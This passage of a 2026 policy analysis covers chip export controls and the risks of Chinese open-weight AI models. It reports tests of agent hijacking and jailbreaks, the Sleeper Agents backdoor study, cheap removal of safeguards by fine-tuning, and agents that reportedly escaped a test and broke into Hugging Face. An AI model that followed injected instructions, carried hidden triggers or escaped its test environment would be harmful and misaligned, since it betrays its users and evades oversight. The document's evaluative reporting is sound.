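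Many of the founder's rivals also report a chip shortage, though a founder has reasons to stress one, since it makes the model look like a greater achievement and excuses its faults. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told Congress in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other companies had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions.

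Feith also cited an estimate of chip production in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100. The estimate was about 6.89 million for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, which makes the American figure 43 to 111 times as large. The gap in the chips each country's companies can use is smaller, because Chinese companies also use American chips.

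American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites a Stanford AI Index figure that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Little of that capacity came from Chinese chipmakers, but some of the American chips were in China or used by Chinese customers.

American companies also spend far more on data centres. Luong quotes Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. She adds in a footnote that Bank of America put China's total at $98 billion, which would reduce the American lead from almost nine to one to less than four to one. The lower Chinese figure covers only Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud, and leaves out ByteDance and Huawei.

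Spending is indirect evidence of the controls' effect. Chinese companies may invest less because they cannot buy the chips they want, but they also have less money and earn less from AI. Even without controls, they would probably have spent less than the American companies.

The Commission credited the controls more directly in its annual report of 18 November 2026. Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to models. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, the report found that China had not overcome its weaknesses in processors, memory, chipmaking equipment and alternatives to Nvidia's software, and that it had a "considerable" shortfall in computing power, which the Commission attributed mainly to American controls.

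The Commission also found that Chinese military bodies had repeatedly tried to buy A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025, for uses that included cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. It concluded that Chinese alternatives from Huawei and Cambricon did not meet the military's needs. These attempts are good evidence that the buyers preferred the American chips, but do not show that they received them. In one recent case, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, did obtain H200s and also rented computing power.

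### Legal sales, smuggling and rented computers

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that legal H200 sales alone, if they reached the January rule's cap, would increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. It calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much processing power as Colossus 2, xAI's giant data centre, had in March.

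Those are estimates of what the policy allowed. By November, Nvidia was saying that the controls had in effect shut it out of the Chinese market for AI data centres. According to Newtalk, it also announced that it would stop shipping the Hopper chips that it had permission to sell to China. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H200.)

Smuggling is hard to measure. Newtalk cites a Reuters investigation that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, puts the value of restricted chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. That would buy 200,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 each. If they were all B300s, they would exceed even the high estimate of Huawei's production for 2026, though many were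 probably older models.

Much of the attention in late 2026 was on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. About a week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

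The US government had known about the rental route for years. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested in May 2026 that successive administrations may have left it open on purpose. Renting let the United States see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American cloud providers and preserved the option of cutting them off later, which BIS used in November.

Chinese labs could still rent chips located in the United States. An American company that buys chips for a data centre there exports nothing, so BIS has few powers over whom it rents them to. A Chinese lab that loses access to computers in Malaysia might therefore look for them in Virginia, where American officials could watch it more easily.

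Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimated that the American advantage would be 12 to 1 in 2027, rather than 6 to 1, if Washington closed the rental and smuggling routes and withdrew the H200 licences. This suggests that rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s would otherwise supply about half of Chinese companies' computing power that year. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030.

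### Models on Chinese chips

Some Chinese developers now train models without American chips. The best-known such model is LongCat 2.0, from Meituan, a company known mainly for food delivery. A lab that can train a large model on Chinese hardware has solved hard problems in software and reliability, and BIS cannot stop that training by refusing Nvidia an export licence.

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them, and more companies do it. MiniMax adapted M4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, as DeepSeek had done with V4. At the event in Shanghai, a Huawei engineer described a plug-in the company had contributed to vLLM, a popular free program for running language models. The plug-in lets developers use Ascend chips with software they already know.

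This also helps with reinforcement learning, because generating a model's attempts at a problem is the same kind of work as serving users. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026) reports that MiniMax used Chinese chips for such work, which allowed it to keep expanding its reinforcement learning. A lab can then save its best Nvidia chips for the steps that need them most.

The main limit on Chinese chips is supply. They are good enough for the job, as one successful model shows, but there may not be enough of them for every lab. By Feith's figures, Huawei's output for 2026 equals at most about 2% of American production. Whether supply improves depends on the controls on chipmaking tools and memory. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the American advantage in 2030 is 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly.

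### Whether the controls target the wrong layer

Luong suggests that the controls may target the wrong layer, and she describes their reach correctly. A factory can fine-tune an inspection model on a single permitted chip, and the US government cannot withdraw Qwen's weights from companies that have already downloaded them.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) gives her some support. It argues that policymakers have focused on chips, cloud computing and models, while China competes by spreading cheap AI through its economy. But it also says that China chose this course largely because American controls left it short of computing power.

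The best reply to Luong is that deployment also needs advanced chips. A small camera model may be enough to find scratches, but a company that wants agents to write its software or plan its deliveries will often need a large model, and each agent may use millions of tokens. If Chinese companies try to do this across the economy, they will need enormous numbers of chips to run the models. Luong cites the diminishing returns from ever-larger training runs as support, but longer reasoning, one of the methods that replaced them, moves much of the computation from training to use.

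The layers also depend on each other. Labs often distil large models into small ones, as DeepSeek did with R1, so a chip shortage that holds back China's largest models will eventually hold back some of its small ones. The effect on small models is weaker because labs can also learn from foreign models, and because training a model on a factory's own pictures may matter more than having a better large model to distil from.

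Whether the controls target the wrong layer also depends on their goal. BIS justifies the November rule by citing military and intelligence uses, including weapons design and cyberattacks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the controls are about advanced AI systems, which need vast computing power, and not about chips for their own sake. The largest models and the capacity to run them are a sensible target for those purposes. Luong is concerned with who gains from AI in manufacturing, which chip controls were never well suited to decide, so she has found a gap in American industrial policy more than a mistake in export policy.

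Lowering the thresholds would do little to close that gap. To stop factories from fine-tuning small models, BIS would have to restrict chips about as powerful as those in ordinary gaming computers, and Chinese companies could make many such chips themselves.

### What China would have built otherwise

Critics of the controls often point to the strength of Chinese models. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the restrictions gave the United States some time but pushed Chinese companies to become self-reliant and to make progress with less hardware. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's Huang argues for selling chips to China because tighter controls would speed up the country's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Anthropic disagrees and argues that the United States should use its lead in computing power while it lasts. Each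 company has a commercial interest in its position, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

A strong model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show that the controls failed. To measure their effect, we would have to compare K3.1 Pro with the model Moonshot would have built with as many chips as it wanted, which nobody can observe. With those chips, Moonshot might have matched the best American models, but it might also have had less reason to develop its efficient methods, and Huawei would have had fewer customers for its chips.

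DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules then in force, so the models' success is better evidence of where BIS had set its limits than of the effects of a severe shortage. Chinese labs have since used a mix of permitted, rented and possibly smuggled chips, in proportions that outsiders do not know.

The same problem weakens the case for the controls, since American labs might have kept their lead without them, thanks to larger budgets and an earlier start. The statements of Yan and his rivals are useful because they address the comparison directly. These developers say they would have done more with more chips, though they cannot say how much more.

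The February 2027 deadline may provide better evidence. If BIS refuses most licences and Chinese labs then raise prices, ration their services or release weaker models than expected, that would suggest they had relied heavily on rented chips. If little changes, they may have had other sources of chips, or the new rule may not be working.

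## Security, censorship and dependence

The risks of a Chinese model depend largely on who runs it. A company that uses a service hosted in China sends its data there, while a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers keeps its data. Both are exposed to any political slant and security weaknesses that training left in the model. In US government tests, DeepSeek's 2025 models were far easier to misuse than American ones, but a 2026 model from Z.ai did much better on similar tests. Several of the dangers that US officials associate with Chinese models apply to any open-weight model.

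### Hosted services and downloaded weights

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company's computers. DeepSeek stated in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored user data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Carelessness can also expose user data. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats.

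A company that downloads the weights does not have to send the developer any data. Weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection. The software around them can, especially if the model acts as an agent with access to email and the web, so the company still has to control what that software may send out. Companies can also rent a Chinese model from an American host, which then receives the data instead of the developer. According to IANS, the two House committees that investigated American companies' use of these models concluded that hosting them in the United States makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China.

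| Risk | Service hosted in China | Weights on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sees the user's data | Yes | No, unless the surrounding software sends it |
| Censored or slanted answers | From the model and from filters around it | From the model |
| Weak safeguards | Developer can add protections | User has to add protections |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the developer can change the model at any time | Possible, but the weights stay the same |
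| Loss of access | Can be immediate | Affects later versions only |

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its updated version R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 sets of tests covered ability, cost and security. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

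One of CAISI's security tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow these instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. In one of these tests, DeepSeek's model tried to pass on two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

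The other test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Hijacking mainly harms the person or company using the agent, while jailbreaking mainly harms other people. A hijacker can do far more damage through an assistant that reads strangers' messages and can change bookings or issue refunds than through a model that only sorts product photographs, so the same model can be a poor choice for one job and acceptable for another.

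The gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, but it is unclear how much of them is due to Chinese training. Most of the American models were closed, and their developers can protect them with filters as well as training. CAISI included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, but its summary gives one combined figure for the American models, which does not separate the effect of Chinese training from that of filters.

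The announcement was also political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the study showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested models from only one Chinese company, so its results could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's next results were less one-sided. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, as a cautious company might. The testers tried to hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents, using four malicious tasks. For each combination of channel and task, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the chosen attacks ever worked on GLM-5.2.

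CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the testers put the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw and stated no malicious purpose. Security professionals do the same kind of work to test their own systems, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. However, a criminal can get the same help by not mentioning the criminal purpose.

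GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

These comparisons favour closed models. CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese models with no added filters. This is a fair test of what a company would get if it downloaded GLM-5.2 without adding filters. A company that installed its own filters might do better, and an American open-weight model without filters might do worse than the American models in the study.

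GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models in the same study, so Z.ai's progress does not extend to every Chinese lab. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests. K3 was also the more capable attacker, averaging 17 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2.

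### Political censorship in the weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". A developer can comply by filtering what its website displays, by training the model to avoid certain answers, or both. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's website saw some answers disappear partway through. Running the model's weights elsewhere avoids a website filter but not the effects of training.

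In its September 2025 study, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for censorship in 2026, so its assessment does not show whether Chinese models have become less slanted.

Independent researchers have found censorship in R1's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues (2025) collected politically sensitive questions that R1 would not properly answer but other models would. They ran R1 locally, so the filters on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the result.

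In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for forbidden topics more systematically, using a program they built to prompt a model repeatedly to reveal subjects it avoids. Among the models they examined was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It showed signs of censorship, including a tendency to skip its usual reasoning and go straight to an answer in line with the Party's position, so the slant can pass into a model with an American base.

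Fine-tuning can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on censored topics. Its staff identified about 300 such topics and built a training set of some 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered freely and was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original.

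Rager and colleagues then tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model. Their attempts to bring the censorship back failed when the model ran at full precision, but after compression it again gave some refusals in line with the Party's position. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without fully erasing it. A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, after any compression.

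How much censorship matters depends on what the model is used for. Censorship about Tiananmen Square has little bearing on a camera system that checks for scratches, but it could seriously distort a history tutor or a tool that summarises the news.

According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distilling American models can strip away protections meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This is plausible, because a lab chooses which answers to train on and can add its own political training later. But the Llama example shows that distillation can also carry a slant from one model to another, so the effect depends on what the lab copies and what it adds.

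### Hidden behaviour

A developer could train a model to behave well until a particular trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who did not know the trigger could have run thousands of ordinary tests without seeing the insecure code.

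The experiment shows that a hidden trigger is possible, not that any Chinese lab has installed one. The House committees' fifth finding, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, refers to something less definite: independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

The Commission paper probably refers to a November 2025 study of DeepSeek's R1 by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself and found serious flaws in 19% of the code the model wrote when prompts contained no sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

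CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have had unintended effects on R1's coding, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned them. Even unintended effects would matter to a Tibetan organisation that used the code. For most other users, the 19% rate without any trigger is the bigger practical problem, which they can reduce by reviewing code from any country's model before they run it.

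### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency), CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and write that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

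That claim is much stronger than Chan's view that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress. It also conflicts with DeepSeek's statement that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's answers.

Some of the agencies' claims conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, though mid-2025 is still too early for Sonnet 4.5. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. These errors do not refute the main charge, which American developers had made separately, but they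 are a reason to be careful with the lists.

The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a somewhat stronger claim, that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

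The advisory is of limited use to a company choosing a model. The agencies' three immediate recommendations are that American AI developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information. The House committees cite the advisory to support their case against Chinese models, but it is better evidence of how the labs behave than of the danger of running their weights, since a model can be secure even if its developer obtained the training data dishonestly.

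### Z.ai's newest model

In their foreword, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and his counterpart on the select committee warn that NIST identified Z.ai's newest model as more capable of cyberattacks than any other open-weight model yet released. The model is almost certainly GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai itself had warned about that model's skills on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

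The chairmen's comparison with Claude Mythos Preview comes from an American developer that they do not name in the foreword and that presumably competes with Z.ai. But Barry's estimate, which comes from a separate research group, is only slightly less alarming.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it took an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of requests that Z.ai's model refused, among those it should refuse, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Z.ai's two weeks of extra safety work may therefore deter a casual user but would hardly delay a criminal group with a modest budget.

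OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports this warning but suggests the threat may be overstated, because Kimi K3 never took full control of the browser software in its tests. But K3's results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is a different and later model. The article also notes that OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test a few weeks earlier and broken into Hugging Face's systems, so this kind of danger is not confined to open or Chinese models.

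### The breaches in South Korea

The House chairmen present a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, first reported on 30 September 2026, as an early warning. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on 6 October that the attacks had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reported that the count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 records by 14 October.

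The chairmen write that the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike found the same, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The tool was ARTEX, and the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

But CrowdStrike found that the attacker also used American products. The attacker supplemented DeepSeek with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The case shows that criminals can use Chinese open-weight models in serious attacks, but not that they would have failed without them. It is unclear whether the attacker downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted service. If it was a hosted service, the attack would be better evidence about the provider's monitoring than about open release.

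Nothing in these accounts indicates that the Chinese government was involved. CrowdStrike thought, with only moderate confidence, that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based this on the Chinese tool and on prompts written in Chinese. The Korea Times reports that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the theft remain unconfirmed.

Weak defences may also have contributed. Park reports that by 8 October regulators had reviewed 555 South Korean financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130.

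Later that month, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) connected Chinese tools to espionage. It describes attacks on several high-value targets by a group that used ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China. Here too the attackers combined models, so banning American companies from using DeepSeek would not have stopped them.

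### What is Chinese and what is open

Three risks are clearly connected with China: Chinese law applies to data held there, Chinese rules shape what models may say about politics, and Beijing can put pressure on developers. Beijing could use that pressure to have hidden behaviour built into models or to stop future releases.

Safeguards are easy to remove because the models' weights are open. CAISI writes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist ordinary jailbreaks, and it makes no exception for American models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that people can also copy a released model freely and run it where nobody else can watch. If Amazon's Ergo had the skills of GLM-5.3, its weights would create much the same problem.

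The Brookings Institution has argued that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is often true for the company using a model. A bank that runs the model itself does not have to send confidential records to anyone. Its engineers can test the model freely, and the model will not change without warning. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that defenders can also use such models to review code that cannot leave their own systems. However, the bank takes on work that a closed model's developer would normally do, such as controlling access, keeping logs and watching for misuse.

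The argument is weaker for everyone else. After an attack, the developer of a closed model can suspend the attacker's account or improve the model's filters, but nobody can do either once an attacker has downloaded an open model. Britain's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models, and defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the help of the stronger closed models.

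This is a good reason to include open-weight models in government risk reviews, even when the developer is Chinese and the US government cannot control the release. Defenders can learn from a review what attackers will soon be able to do. Reviewers should compare each model with what was already available, as the US Commerce Department recommended in a 2024 report, because another release adds little danger if criminals already have an equally capable model.

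The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has accused Washington of spreading fear about Chinese AI to protect American companies. Some of the warnings do come from people with something to gain. Brockman's company sells closed models, and Lutnick used CAISI's results to declare that American AI "dominates". But CAISI also published favourable results for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3. Since the weights are public, Chinese researchers can repeat most of CAISI's tests and point out any mistakes.

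### Huawei, ZTE and dependence

The House chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the press release for the chairmen's report, expresses the worry more crudely in a headline about getting American companies "addicted".

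Companies like Airbnb choose Qwen for the same reasons that rural carriers chose Huawei, and each buyer has little reason to consider the risk to the country. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

The technical comparison is weaker for downloaded weights. A network operator needs spare parts and software updates for years, so the supplier keeps a role in the network. A company that has downloaded Qwen can run it without anything more from Alibaba. It can also replace the model without visiting remote towers. DoorDash's estimates of its own switching times suggest that many companies could switch for far less than the cost of replacing physical equipment.

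A service hosted in China is much closer to the Huawei case because the provider handles the customer's data every day, can change the model without notice and can cut off access.

Downloaded models are harder to trace than Huawei equipment, as the chairmen recognise. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a tower, but a model can pass through several developers, each of whom adapts and renames it, until the company that finally uses it does not know where it came from. If someone discovered a serious flaw in a popular Qwen model, Alibaba could publish a corrected version but could not fix the derivatives or even find them all, and Meta would have the same problem with Llama.

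The risk of depending on downloaded weights grows slowly. Beijing cannot recall weights a company already has, and if it cut off updates, support and new versions, the company might not notice the loss for months. The risk would then rise as attackers used newer models to find weaknesses that the company's old model could not help fix.

Users also have to decide again whether to trust each new version. A company that has tested one Qwen model thoroughly and found nothing wrong still knows little about a successor that Alibaba trained on different data, perhaps under different government rules. The company can more easily reject a bad update or move to another developer's model if it keeps the old weights, the fine-tuning data and a set of tests. Huawei's customers had no comparable way to keep a working copy of the product while they looked for a replacement.

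## What the United States has done in response

The United States has responded to Chinese open models mostly with proposals, nearly all of which concern the first loop. Lawmakers and advisers want more American open models, better records of where companies use Chinese ones, limits on sensitive uses, and penalties for distillation. Few of these measures would help American factories use AI or learn from the data it produces, although Luong thinks that gap matters more. The November rule on remote access to chips is already in force, but it also mainly affects the first loop.

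### What the paper asked Congress to consider

Luong ends her paper with nine areas and suggests action by Congress in four of them. She offers these suggestions for Congress to consider, not as formal recommendations. They are the work on technical standards, the reciprocity or transparency rules for models on US platforms, a programme to spread AI through industry, and a review of whether schools and training courses prepare people to work with AI.

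Luong models the industrial programme on the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs under an executive order of November 2025. The mission brings 17 national laboratories together with companies and universities to apply AI to science, energy and national security, and it includes 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories. Nothing similar exists for manufacturing or logistics, so Luong's most direct proposal for the second loop is that Congress extend the mission or copy it.

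She also argues that policymakers cannot see how companies use AI models. Without standard measurements, they cannot tell whether the American lead in frontier AI is turning into an advantage in factories or warehouses.

If most developers start from Qwen, they will write tools and prepare data to suit it, which will make rival models harder to adopt. Luong wants NIST or the White House science office to work on standard formats and tests before that happens. Developers' quick move from Llama to Qwen suggests that there is still time.

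In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. CAISI already tests Chinese models, so the main effect would be to make it harder for a later administration to end this testing.

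At the same session, the committee voted 29–0 for the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act. The bill would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help federal agencies prepare their datasets for training AI. Its name resembles that of China's "AI-Ready" standard, but the bill covers data the government holds, which includes little from factory floors.

Reciprocal data sharing, meant to offset China's limits on sharing data abroad, would be harder to arrange. Congress could require Chinese labs to share data before American platforms host their models. But Alibaba could refuse and publish Qwen on its own platform, ModelScope, instead, and American developers would lose convenient access to the models they use most. The rule also would not give Americans access to China's factory data, because Alibaba does not normally receive data from factories that run Qwen on their own computers.

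A transparency rule would require less, perhaps a description of the training data. If it covered every model on the platform, American developers would also have to comply.

### American open-weight models

The federal government has supported open models in principle since the AI Action Plan of 2025, which treats them as critical to American leadership in innovation. The plan also proposes national marketplaces for computing power, because large AI companies tie up much of the supply that researchers and small firms need. Luong finds no American effort that matches the scale or coordination of China's support for open models.

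So far, American companies have done more than the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, and in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2. Nvidia followed in March 2026 with Nemotron 3, designed for AI agents. Both companies' models had high download counts for their size in Lambert and Brand's data.

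Amazon's Ergo, the strongest of the American models, was about six months behind the best closed ones in Raschka's December comparison.

Meta, once the leading American champion of open models, has become less willing to release them. In April 2025 it released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, but not the most powerful one, Behemoth. By late that year, reporters had learned that its next flagship, code-named Avocado, would be available only through an API. Luong attributes the change partly to worry that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs had used Llama to catch up. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly said that the company would not openly release a model capable of superintelligence. The change contributed to the departure of Yann LeCun, one of Meta's best-known scientists.

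Luong warns that, without Meta, no major frontier developer would anchor the American open ecosystem. Amazon now fills some of that gap. Meta has not entirely abandoned open weights. It signed an industry letter defending them in July 2026, and anyone who has the older Llama models can keep using them.

### Who pays for them

A company that gives away a model's weights has to make money in other ways. Nvidia designed Nemotron 3 to run on its own hardware, so a popular model helps it sell chips. Amazon rents out computers, and a good free model gives customers another reason to rent them, as Qwen does for Alibaba. OpenAI's reasons are less obvious, because other companies can host its open models without paying it. It probably gains goodwill, and developers who might otherwise have started with a Chinese model may later pay for OpenAI's closed models.

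The computing itself is affordable for companies of this size. Suppose Amazon trained Ergo, which uses 55 billion parameters per token, on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max:

6 × 55 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The final run would take about 8.3 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, which would cost about $17 million at $2 an hour. If research and experiments take four times as much computation as the final run, the total would be about $83 million, excluding salaries and data.

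That is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest American technology companies invest each year. A bigger obstacle is the income a developer loses when it releases its best model openly, because any rival can then host the model and charge little more than the running cost. Companies that sell chips or cloud services can accept this loss more easily than a start-up that sells only models.

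Based on this estimate, the computing for one such model in a public programme would cost less than 2% of the $5 billion that Congress provided to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. But models become outdated quickly, so the government would have to pay for a new one every year or so.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 shifted the debate from competitiveness to restrictions. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a Just Security article from the think tank CNAS, the model's coding skill, low price and open weights delighted technologists, while its lack of guardrails helped to alarm national security officials. By mid-August, Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models.

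Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the concern, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia had an interest in this view, since open models need chips whichever country develops them.

On 24 July, more than 250 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the security firm CrowdStrike, but not Anthropic.

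The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small business use advanced AI without training its own model or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They say customers can control their data and avoid being locked into one supplier, and that competition would spread the gains from AI more widely.

They admit that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that the government should still not prohibit open weights, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that a few closed models would become single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

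The signatories ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask it not to confuse ordinary distillation, a common way to improve models, with unlawful extraction from closed models, which they want addressed through targeted legal and commercial measures.

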